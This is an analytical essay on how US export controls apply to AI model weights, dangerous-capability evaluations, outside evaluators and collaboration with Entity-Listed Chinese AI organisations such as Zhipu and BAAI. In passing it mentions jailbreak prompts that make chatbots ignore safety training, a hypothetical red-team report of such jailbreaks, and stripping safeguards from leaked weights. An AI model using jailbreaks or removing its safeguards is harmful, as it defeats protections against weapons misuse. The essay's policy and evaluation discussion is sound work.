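BIS justified the control on the grounds that model weights are hard to produce but easy to copy. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or other developers can work them out, but training the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. A country that cannot buy the chips therefore has good reason to obtain weights trained by someone else, and chip controls do not prevent this.

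Ordinary computers can copy a model's weights, and BIS thought that after even one leak it would be difficult to stop them spreading worldwide. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to design a biological weapon, and removing those safeguards is much harder through an interface. BIS hoped that slowing the spread of each new generation of models would give people time to understand the risks and develop protections.

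I would put most weight on the point about copying, which holds however the threshold is drawn.

The threshold itself is easier to criticise. BIS relied on a consensus that more training improves performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers constantly change their architectures and methods, and a later model can do more with the same number of operations. The count also excludes the computing a model uses when it answers, although longer reasoning often improves the answer. BIS admitted that better measures might emerge and promised to consider them. An advantage of counting operations is that developers budget for them before training starts, so a company would know in advance that its model would need a licence, whereas it might discover a dangerous ability only after months of testing.

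Because the rule exempted open weights, a company could have published a model trained with 10^27 operations for anyone to download, but would have needed a licence to send the same file privately to a Brazilian hospital. BIS defended the exemption in January 2025 on the grounds that it knew of no open model above the threshold and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now", including the chance for small independent groups to study whether models are safe. If open models come close to the best closed ones, the adjustable threshold means that the control mostly falls away. At best, the control delays access to a given model until an open one catches up. Whether that delay is worth the licensing work depends on how far behind open models are, which changes from one release to the next.

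A licence requirement also does not stop people from stealing weights. To address theft, the rule set security conditions for weights stored abroad, but it set none for weights stored in the United States. A lab could have kept its best model on a badly protected server in California without breaking the export rules. BIS could fairly answer that export law covers what leaves the country, and that domestic security needs a different law. Even so, the control on weights could protect only part of what it was meant to protect, which is a reason to want a domestic security law as well.

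The controls on model weights would probably have had little effect on ordinary business. BIS believed that developers kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves, and customers could still use the models over the internet. American companies could also store their weights in most foreign countries under an exception, if the facilities were secure enough.

The rule would have burdened safety researchers outside the listed countries more, because some of their work cannot be done through an interface. If the lab is willing, having it run the experiments for them is a reasonable substitute. This works less well when an institute wants to check the lab's claims about its own model, since the lab would control the evidence.

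## Can dangerous-capability evaluations be shared or released?

To check a lab's claims about the most serious risks, an outside institute needs access to the model and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. These evaluations are more likely than other safety research to contain technology that BIS controls, because they cover the same subjects as some of the strictest entries on the control list.

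Labs can nearly always share their methods and scores. They need to be more careful with answer keys and with the model's best answers.

### The parts of an evaluation

One report often contains several kinds of information, and the lab has to classify each one. The table applies to unpublished material.

| Part of the evaluation | Could it contain controlled technology? |
|---|---|
| Method (how testers choose tasks, prompt the model and mark its answers) | Rarely |
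| Questions | Sometimes, if they describe a procedure in detail |
| Answer keys and marking guides | More often, especially if they explain the answers |
| The model's outputs | Depends on what the model wrote |
| Scores | Almost never |
| Technical details of the model | Normally EAR99, if they are technology at all |

How much an answer key reveals depends heavily on the test's format. The key to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, but a marking guide for long answers may set out every step of a correct procedure and the mistakes that experts have learned to avoid, so someone could use it as a manual.

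The model's outputs are difficult to classify before a test because nobody knows what they will contain. If the model repeats a textbook, its answer reveals only published information. If it combines scattered facts into a working procedure that nobody has written down, the procedure may be unpublished technology. A procedure that doesn't work is hardly "necessary" for producing anything, but most readers couldn't tell that it fails. An expert's corrections would show them, so a transcript that includes those corrections may be the most sensitive file in the project.

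A model's outputs can violate export controls even if using the model over the internet is not itself an export. BIS's old opinions on cloud software assumed no transfer of technology. They offer little protection if a tester in Berlin gets an American model to write out controlled technology, because the technology has then reached Berlin.

### Biological and chemical technology

The control list covers certain pathogens and toxins, some of their genetic material, potential ingredients of chemical weapons, and some of the equipment used to make them. It also covers the technology for developing or producing many of these items. The American lists largely follow those of the Australia Group, which *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes as an informal venue, dating from 1985, where countries harmonise their controls on chemical and biological weapons.

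Unusually, exporting technology for developing or producing a listed pathogen generally requires a licence for every foreign country, including Canada. An American lab can normally send unpublished training code to a government safety institute in London without a licence, but it may need one before sending a detailed marking guide on a listed virus.

These entries use the narrower word "required", so they don't cover general laboratory skill. Knowing how to keep a cell culture free of contamination, for example, helps with thousands of harmless organisms and is not peculiar to any listed one. But "required" is hard to apply to biology. In BIS's example of a product controlled at 400 MHz, an engineer can identify which techniques bring the product to that threshold. A virus is listed by name, without a threshold, so careful lawyers could disagree about which steps in growing it, if any, count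 as "peculiarly responsible".

### Hacking tests and vulnerability disclosure

BIS created its main entries for hacking tools in October 2021 to carry out decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. These entries cover technology for developing "intrusion software", which is roughly software that defeats a computer's defences to take its data or change how it runs, and products that generate, control or deliver such software. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, they do not cover intrusion software itself. If a lab's model writes a working attack, the entries may therefore cover the model's notes on how to develop the attack but not the attack program.

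Exports under these entries need a licence to every country except Canada, unless an exception applies. The main exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), permits many transfers but has tighter limits for Country Group D, which includes China and Russia.

Such controls worried security researchers, who routinely send details of software flaws across borders to get them fixed. BIS added a note that excludes technology from the relevant entries when people share it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Akin Gump adds that such technology is EAR99.

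HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) quotes a definition of vulnerability disclosure that covers identifying or reporting a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", for the purpose of resolving it. Suppose a model under test finds a flaw in a web server that volunteers in Germany maintain. The lab can send them an explanation of the flaw and how an attacker would exploit it. If the lab sends the same explanation to a German AI company as a question for its next hacking test, the note doesn't apply, because the company isn't repairing the server. The lab would then need to rely on ACE or publish the explanation.

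The allowance has other limits. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept's New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that the note belongs to the technology entry, so it applies whether or not the recipient is a government. However, it does not release a controlled software tool that a tester attaches to the report. ACE has a separate exclusion for vulnerability disclosure to non-government recipients, but no general equivalent for governments in Group D. The eCFR text does allow transfers to the national incident-response teams of a few of those countries.

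A prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training probably isn't intrusion software, because it changes what the model says without breaking into the computer that runs it. The prompt would normally be EAR99 even if the lab never reported it to the developer.

### Nuclear and military information

An evaluation about nuclear weapons can fall under several other sets of rules. The Energy Department controls much of the unpublished nuclear technology and assistance that Americans provide to foreigners, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of nuclear material and equipment. The Atomic Energy Act also has a category called Restricted Data, which includes information about designing and making nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. The category can apply even to information that a private person worked out alone, so a lab that writes its own difficult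 questions on weapon design can't assume it may share the answers.

ITAR, the arms export rules, covers chemical warfare agents, some biological agents modified to be more harmful, and the technical data for them. A chemical weapons evaluation could therefore include one question that falls under the EAR, about a precursor with industrial uses, and another that falls under ITAR, about the weapon. The lab has to separate these questions before it can rely on the EAR's generous treatment of published information.

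### How the WMDP team filtered its questions

The best-documented attempt to release a dangerous-capability test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Researchers have since used a smaller version, with about 1,270 biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions (*Distinguishable Deletion*, 2026).

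The team asked about precursors to the most dangerous knowledge, individual components of it and closely related topics, rather than about that knowledge directly. It reasoned that a model without this neighbouring knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

Experts then flagged questions they thought contained sensitive information, and the team immediately dropped them. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked every question in those subjects. Finally, with help from outside lawyers, the team assessed whether publication complied with the EAR and ITAR.

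The legal check and the safety check had different purposes. Publishing dual-use technology takes it outside the EAR, so a question could pass an EAR review and still be unwise to post. ITAR is stricter because it requires approval before some kinds of public release. The lawyers' ITAR review was therefore probably more likely than their EAR review to stop a question that the experts had already accepted.

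Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions, kept them as a private test, and used them to check whether the public questions were a fair substitute. They tested two open models before and after "unlearning", a procedure that alters a model to remove its knowledge of a subject. Each time, each model's accuracy was similar on the private and public sets. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65.5 per cent to 29.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The similar scores on the two sets suggest that a team can leave out its most sensitive questions and still measure what it wants to, although the evidence comes from two fairly weak models and one subject.

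The paper had co-authors at institutions in India and Japan as well as the United States. The exclusion for manuscripts probably covered draft questions that the team shared with foreign co-authors for publication, but not any sharing of the 122 questions after the team decided to keep them private.

### Tests that stay private

Some newer tests keep all their questions private. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used several existing tests to study how much AI models help beginners with biology problems. Participants had to agree not to share the questions outside the study. This secrecy keeps the questions out of later models' training data and limits what a malicious reader could learn.

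One of those tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has potential dual-use relevance but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Another, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. That subject is much closer to the control list, so the test's owners have more reason to check each answer before sharing it. The Beam report could still give scores on both tests, because a score reveals almost nothing about the questions.

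In a confidential study of beginners, showing a foreign participant in the United States a question that contains controlled technology is a deemed export. The risk is small for most questions, since describing a failed experiment reveals much less than explaining how to fix it. Researchers can reduce the risk further by withholding the marking guide from participants.

Testing a model can send the questions abroad, as when an American evaluator submits private questions to a model running on servers in Paris. The exclusion for encrypted files doesn't help, because the model can't process the questions in encrypted form. An evaluator with export-controlled questions could instead download an open-weight model and run it on a computer in California.

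### Why publishing can be easier than sharing privately

Suppose a team in Boston has written a marking guide containing unpublished advice from virologists about growing a listed virus. It wants a government institute in London to check the guide. If the advice is controlled technology, the team needs a licence to email it to London. Posting the guide on the team's website for everyone would be more reckless, but export law doesn't restrict that, because the EAR no longer apply to the guide once it is public.

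The puzzle affects less material than one might expect, because published facts stay outside the EAR even when someone repeats them in a private file. Li and colleagues wrote many of the WMDP biology questions from published papers and tried to choose subjects where disclosure would add little risk. A team could have privately sent most questions of that kind to London without a licence.

The newer tests are more exposed to the problem because they measure practical experience that experts often don't write down. That experience is useful for testing a model because it is unpublished, so the model can't simply look it up. The more an institute can learn from a test about real danger, the more likely the team is to need a licence to share it.

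BIS has a sensible reason for excluding published information, since requiring a licence to send a friend something already on a public website would achieve nothing. But this is a poor reason for letting an author avoid the licence requirement by publishing dangerous information for the first time. The justification for that has to be the value of open science, constitutional limits, or the guess that few people want to publish such information.

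If the team in Boston emails the guide privately, publishing it later doesn't excuse the email. The team can instead apply for a licence, remove the controlled passages, or keep the guide in Boston and mark the answers there. This last option often works well, because the institute can send its model's answers to Boston and get scores back.

### What still restrains a publisher

A publisher who complies with the EAR's licensing rules may still break other rules. Those on military technical data and Restricted Data still apply, as does the EAR's own ban on supporting certain weapons programmes. It is also a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about how to make one, while intending it to be used for a violent federal crime or knowing that the recipient intends such a crime.

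These criminal offences depend on intent or knowledge, so they would seldom apply to a safety team that publishes a test in good faith but misjudges the danger. Contracts are a more practical restraint, and for most of what a private evaluation contains, they are much stricter than export law. A lab may forbid an evaluator from releasing model outputs, and the experts who wrote the questions may have agreed to keep them secret. Funders and universities can also require their own reviews.

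### Evaluators who see unpublished details

An outside evaluator often sees more than a model's answers to its questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text they generate while working through a problem.

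The EAR have no exemption for evaluators, even for charities working at a lab's invitation. The lab has to treat an evaluator's foreign staff as it treats its own, and sending a file to an evaluator's London office is an ordinary export.

Most of the relevant information is probably EAR99, so a British or Indian evaluator normally won't need a licence. The lab still has to check who is on the team, and it should keep chip designs and biological marking guides out of any folder the whole team can open.

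An evaluator's foreign ties matter more when it passes information on. METR partners with the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. If METR gave either one a lab's unpublished training details, it would be exporting them, even though the lab had shared them with METR lawfully. METR would almost certainly need the lab's permission as well, which would be harder to get than the government's.

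Sharing material with an evaluator also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March and had tried unsuccessfully in May to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A lab has good reason to ask how an evaluator stores material before sending it any, whatever the material's export classification.

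Having evaluators work inside the lab avoids some of these problems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic supplied company hardware and a workspace. The company can then keep the files on its own machines and see which ones each person opens, though the deemed-export rule still applies.

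### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows how much an evaluator may learn that the public doesn't. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw: measurements from training, the computing power used in different kinds of training, scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

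Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is competitive and strategic, and doesn't depend on whether the information needs an export licence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say whether they rested on redacted evidence.

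If the information that Anthropic redacted counts as technology, it remains subject to the EAR, even though a report based on it is online.

METR's own analysis has a better claim to be fundamental research. Anthropic's right to redact non-public information somewhat resembles the review that the exclusion allows a sponsor. But it is unclear whether a company that gives an evaluator access to its files counts as a "sponsor", and the right may also have covered METR's own findings. The terms of an earlier review were harder to reconcile with the exclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, but they were not free to publish the review until it cleared the text.

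Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that the alternative is to give evaluators deep access. Export law adds a small reason to prefer Cotra's approach where disclosure is safe, since a foreign institute can check published evidence without anyone looking up its researchers' nationalities. It is a weak reason to publish commercial secrets, because most of them could be shared with that institute without a licence.

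### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

More outsiders will soon need this kind of access. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

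The accord does not define who may carry out the assessments or what makes them independent, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter qualifications, but the gap also matters for export control because large audit firms often have staff in dozens of countries. Anthropic is already working with Accenture, whose parent company is headquartered in Dublin. An auditor that sends its working papers to a support team overseas exports any unpublished technology they contain.

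The companies can deal with most of this in the contract by limiting the work to named people, requiring the auditor to keep controlled files in the United States, and separating the public findings from a technical annex. A team of US citizens and green-card holders would avoid deemed exports altogether, but requiring one would leave fewer qualified people to choose from, for little benefit when nearly all the material is EAR99.

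A sudden letter from Commerce would be harder to plan for. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have shut out a foreign auditor even if they worked in San Francisco. If a company depends on a single audit team with many foreign members, such a letter could interrupt its safety review just when the government is most worried about the model.

Reviews by the US government raise fewer problems, because showing a file to an American official in Washington isn't an export. But the results and methods of these reviews may be harder to share afterwards. By August 2026, officials had completed the government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, and in September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* urged President Trump to publish it. If a review method stays confidential, an American lab can't rely on the published-information exclusion to explain it to a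 partner in Tokyo. The lab may also need the government's permission for reasons unrelated to the EAR.

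## May American researchers work with blacklisted or sanctioned institutions?

An American lab can send most of its unpublished safety work to a partner in Tokyo without a licence, because most of it is EAR99. Sending the same files to a partner on the Entity List usually requires a licence. The list names foreign organisations that the US government believes are acting against American national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of doing so.

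### What a listing forbids

A listing applies when the organisation is a party to the transaction, for example as the buyer, the recipient or the end user. Each entry states which items need a licence, and for many organisations that is everything subject to the EAR. BIS allows almost no licence exceptions for listed organisations. The main one concerns the safety of passenger aircraft in India and Pakistan.

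These rules restrict what goes to the organisation. An American may still read and cite its papers, download its open-weight models and test them on a computer in the United States. They may also send it a published paper or the contents of a public code repository, because published material is not subject to the EAR. The Entity List differs from the Treasury's main sanctions list, which freezes the property of those on it and bars nearly all dealings with them.

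A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names to the list by majority vote but removes them only unanimously, so one department can block a removal. The committee did remove three Indian nuclear organisations in January 2025, in the same notice that added one of China's best-known AI companies.

### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

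That company was Zhipu, which develops the GLM language models. It has been on the list since 16 January 2025, along with nine related companies. BIS said they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, to the Entity List on 25 March 2025. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives one explanation for both BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company on the same floor of the same building. It says the two had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". BIS did not specify which of them did what.

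Exporting any item subject to the EAR to Zhipu or BAAI requires a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BAAI's entry also covers some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. A listing requires reasonable cause based on "specific and articulable facts", but BIS published its conclusions without the facts behind them, so outsiders can't judge how strong either case is.

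Both organisations objected. BAAI said that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, a report for the state-owned *China Daily*. It said it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) also reported that BAAI had asked to be taken off the list. Zhipu said that it had always developed AI to the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

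These statements have some basis. In March 2024 BAAI helped host a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists discussed limits that no AI system should cross. Two months later Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a plan for managing severe risks. This does not disprove the military allegation, since an organisation can work on both safety and defence, but it does mean that the listings affect organisations Western safety researchers had reasons to talk to. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted this effect on cooperation the day after Zhipu was listed.

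Both still appear to be on the list. As of June 2026, BIS had not updated it since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a Reuters story on Zawya. The government had held off adding DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer. An American lab could therefore usually send EAR99 evaluation code to DeepSeek without a licence but not to Zhipu, though the two companies do similar work.

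### Companies that a listed organisation owns

BIS has traditionally applied a listing only to the legal entity it names. That is why Zhipu's nine related companies have their own entries, and why BIS listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese cloud company, in March 2025, two years after listing the parent.

On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that automatically extends listings to any foreign company owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations. In November 2025 it suspended the rule for one year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. BIS has not yet addressed the public comments on the rule and says it will consider them in later rulemaking.

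For now, an American team can treat a start-up that Zhipu half owns as unlisted, unless the start-up has its own entry or the team knows that Zhipu will get the files. If the suspension ends in January, the team will need a licence to send the start-up the same files. A team planning a joint project for 2027 should find out who owns its partner before the project starts.

The affiliates rule concerns ownership, so it would not cover a professor at an unlisted university who also holds a post at BAAI. But BIS can treat a release to someone a listed organisation still employs as a release to the organisation, as its answer about the Indian researcher on sabbatical shows. An American collaborator would be wise to ask which employer the professor is working for on the project and keep a record of the answer.

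### Four kinds of collaboration

Suppose an alignment researcher at an American university wants to work with a colleague at BAAI on detecting deception in language models.

Writing a paper together is the easiest way for American researchers to work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Drafts that co-authors exchange for publication are outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and BAAI's listing doesn't change this because it covers only items subject to the EAR. The American's results are probably outside the EAR too, as fundamental research. A licence may be needed to send BAAI material that the paper will leave out, such as test questions the co-authors plan to keep private, or results that a co-author's employer could still block from publication.

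Exchanging unpublished evaluation code is riskier. The code would normally be EAR99, which needs no licence for most recipients in China but needs one for BAAI. If the American is free to publish the code and intends to, the fundamental research exclusion covers it. The safest course is to post the code publicly and send BAAI the link. If the code has to stay private, the American could score BAAI's answers in the United States and send back only the scores.

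Sending code back to BAAI can be an export, even though receiving it is not. The EAR apply to items in the United States regardless of who wrote them, so a researcher in California who receives BAAI's private code and corrects it may need a licence to send the corrected copy back.

Private technical advice is harder to assess because there is no file to classify. As with the team in Shenzhen that could not reproduce a paper, the American can explain a published method freely, but describing an unpublished fix is probably an export. That export would need no licence for most of China, but it would for BAAI. Most conversations mix published and unpublished material, so a researcher who has to give advice could keep to written answers, which are easier to check beforehand and to prove later.

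An American does not export anything just by attending a closed safety workshop with people from BAAI or listening to them, but revealing information to them may be an export. Results that the American is free to publish and intends to publish are safe to discuss there. The exclusion for open conferences does not cover other information if the organisers invite participants by name. Many such workshops use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without identifying who said it, but this does not make a private meeting open to the public.

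Holding the workshop in San Francisco would not avoid the problem, because revealing technology there to a BAAI employee may count as a release to BAAI. It is unclear how much it would help if the employee attended in a personal capacity. Speakers can avoid most of this problem by clearing their slides and posting them online before the meeting.

### Telling a listed developer that its model is unsafe

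The listings do the most harm to safety when an American finds a dangerous flaw in a listed developer's model. Suppose Zhipu is one of the five developers whose models the evaluation group got to ignore their safety training. The group can normally send its confidential report to the other four, but sending it to Zhipu probably requires a licence, and BIS reviews those applications under a presumption of denial.

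The allowance for vulnerability disclosure does not solve this, because it leaves the technology classified as EAR99, and Zhipu's listing covers EAR99 items too. The group can tell Zhipu only that the flaw exists, or it can publish the attack, which could help criminals before any of the companies had fixed their models.

When BIS listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, it soon issued a temporary licence that let Americans tell Huawei about security flaws, and it later made a narrow version of that permission permanent. The entries for Zhipu and BAAI include no similar permission. A short exemption for safety flaws in AI models would have little downside, because its purpose would be to get a model repaired. BIS would have to word it so that nobody could use it to pass on general training advice.

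### When helping is restricted even without an export

Researchers who share only published information with a listed institution do not need the licence that its listing would otherwise require. However, section 744.6 of the EAR separately limits what "U.S. persons" may do for certain foreign weapons and intelligence programmes, and these limits can apply even when nobody exports anything.

A US person is a citizen, green-card holder or protected person anywhere in the world, a company organised under American law, or anyone in the United States. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore a US person under this rule, despite being a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.

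Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, a US person needs a licence to "support" work on nuclear weapons, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, with some differences between countries. They also need one to support military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Support includes moving items that are not subject to the EAR between foreign countries, and performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these uses or users. Advice can be a service, so an American who advises a Chinese military-intelligence unit may break the rule even if they use only published papers.

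The section excludes published information and fundamental research, but only from a set of extra restrictions on helping China make advanced chips. According to the eCFR, this exclusion does not limit the general prohibitions on weapons and military intelligence. BIS can also tell a particular person in writing that an activity needs a licence, much as it did with Anthropic's models.

These rules do not bar Americans from advising BAAI or Zhipu. Military intelligence broadly means the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces and the equipment that supports them. BIS accused BAAI of developing AI for defence, which is a wider category. An American who advises BAAI on a civilian model, using only published work, normally needs no licence.

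The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed extending the limits to ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence services. In August 2026 the regulation still covered only military intelligence. If the bureau adopted the proposal, its reasons for listing BAAI would matter much more to anyone who advises the institute.

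### The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

On the day it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how these limits apply to AI. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that a US person may need a licence to support the training of AI models for companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, if that person knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

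Lawyers read that condition differently. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused but New Guidance Elevates Risk* argues that the statement, although not a regulation, itself gives exporters the "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the test as knowledge that the item or support "may be used" for such purposes, but BIS's own wording is that the model "will be used" for them. If a general possibility were enough, Americans could hardly help any Chinese developer, since almost any capable model could be useful to a spy. A public warning about Chinese AI in general also gives a researcher little information about any one model.

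Still, not asking questions doesn't protect a researcher. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS says that exporters may not "self-blind". BIS has publicly tied BAAI and Zhipu to China's military, so someone who helps either of them train a model should ask who will use it.

This guidance has no exemption for safety work. BIS defines training as feeding a model large amounts of data and using optimisation algorithms to improve it, which covers training a model to be honest as well as training it to write code. Testing a finished model fits the definition less closely, though the results might assist the next round of training. An American who makes a military-intelligence model more reliable benefits its user, even if the work also makes accidents less likely.

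### How the IEEE went further than the law

Organisations often forbid more than the Entity List requires. BIS listed Huawei in mid-May 2019. About two weeks later the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional society that publishes many of the main journals in its field, told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer serve as reviewers or editors. They could still submit papers and attend conferences.

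The IEEE was presumably worried because manuscripts under review are unpublished, although the exclusion for published information covers them. Some Chinese scientists resigned from IEEE positions in protest. The IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

The mistake lasted less than a week, and caution was understandable given the penalties, but it still harmed the society's reputation in China. Universities and AI labs can make the same mistake less visibly by banning all collaboration with listed organisations. They are entitled to do so, for ethical reasons or to save on legal work, but they should tell their staff that the ban is the employer's choice, because export law allows staff to write a paper with someone at BAAI.

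### Publishing with authors in Iran

The IEEE had been through a similar dispute over Iran, where the main obstacle is the Treasury's sanctions. In 2003 the Treasury said that editing a manuscript by an Iranian author could count as a service to someone in Iran and so need a licence. Congress had exempted "information or informational materials" from such sanctions, but the Treasury read the exemption as covering only finished works.

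In 2004 the Treasury accepted the IEEE's peer review and copy-editing. After publishers and authors sued, it issued a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for. Under that licence Americans may write papers with Iranian academics, review their papers and edit the substance. The licence does not cover work with the Iranian government, but universities and research institutions do not count as part of it for this purpose.

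The licence covers what publishing ordinarily requires. An American could help a co-author in Tehran rewrite the methods section of an alignment paper, but could not rely on the licence to act as a private consultant on the co-author's next model. The licence also doesn't lift separate sanctions on particular institutions, some of which the Treasury has blocked over weapons programmes, so the American should check whether the co-author's university is sanctioned before starting.

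### Standards bodies

Huawei's listing also left American companies unsure whether they could discuss even low-level technology at meetings where Huawei engineers were helping to write technical standards. Staying silent would have given Huawei more influence over those standards. In September 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* allowed some releases to listed organisations without a licence.

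According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities*, that permission covered software and technology that are EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, as well as some cryptography. Participants had to intend to publish the resulting standard. The permission removed only the licence requirements that came from a listing, so embargoes and weapons controls still applied. BIS has since added standards work to the general exclusions in Part 734.

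An American on a committee drafting a public standard for AI testing can therefore explain an unpublished, EAR99 test method to an engineer from Zhipu, if the explanation is part of drafting the standard. The American could not rely on the same rule to help the engineer with Zhipu's own training run. A standards committee may be a better place than a closed workshop to share unpublished safety methods with listed Chinese developers, though committees are slow and the method has to be one a standard could use.

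## Could the government restrict the publication of safety research?

The exclusions that keep most safety research outside the EAR are part of BIS's own regulations, so BIS can change them. The government has other tools, including classification and letters like the one Anthropic received, but most of them apply only to unpublished work. Stopping authors from publishing a paper would be much harder, mainly because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and the press.

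The table shows how far each power could go against research from a private lab.

| Power | Paper already public | Paper awaiting publication | Work nobody plans to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| New control on an emerging technology | No | Only if someone could still block publication | Yes |
| Temporary control-list entry | No | Only if someone could still block publication | Yes |
| Letter requiring a licence | No | Only if someone could still block publication | Yes |
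| Narrower exclusions in the EAR | Possibly, for later exports | Possibly | The EAR already apply |
| Terms in a research contract | Rarely | Yes, if the lab accepted them | Yes, if the lab accepted them |
| Classification | Rarely | Mainly government-funded or nuclear-weapons work | Mainly government-funded or nuclear-weapons work |

New controls, temporary entries and letters all operate through the EAR and leave its exclusions for published information and fundamental research in place, so they have the same reach. If a lab's managers could still withhold a paper, the government could use these powers to restrict private sharing of it, but not to stop the lab from posting it publicly.

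### The 2018 notice on emerging technologies

Section 1758 of ECRA requires the president to run an ongoing interagency process to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work. They must also let the public comment. Commerce must then control the technologies identified, at least by requiring a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo.

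The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started with a request for comments, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which listed AI and machine learning among 14 broad categories. Its examples included deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing, and almost any paper on aligning a chatbot uses at least one of them. Controls on whole categories could have required a licence for much of the unpublished alignment work that American companies share with colleagues from China. But the notice said that Commerce did not want to extend its jurisdiction to technologies outside the EAR, such as fundamental research.

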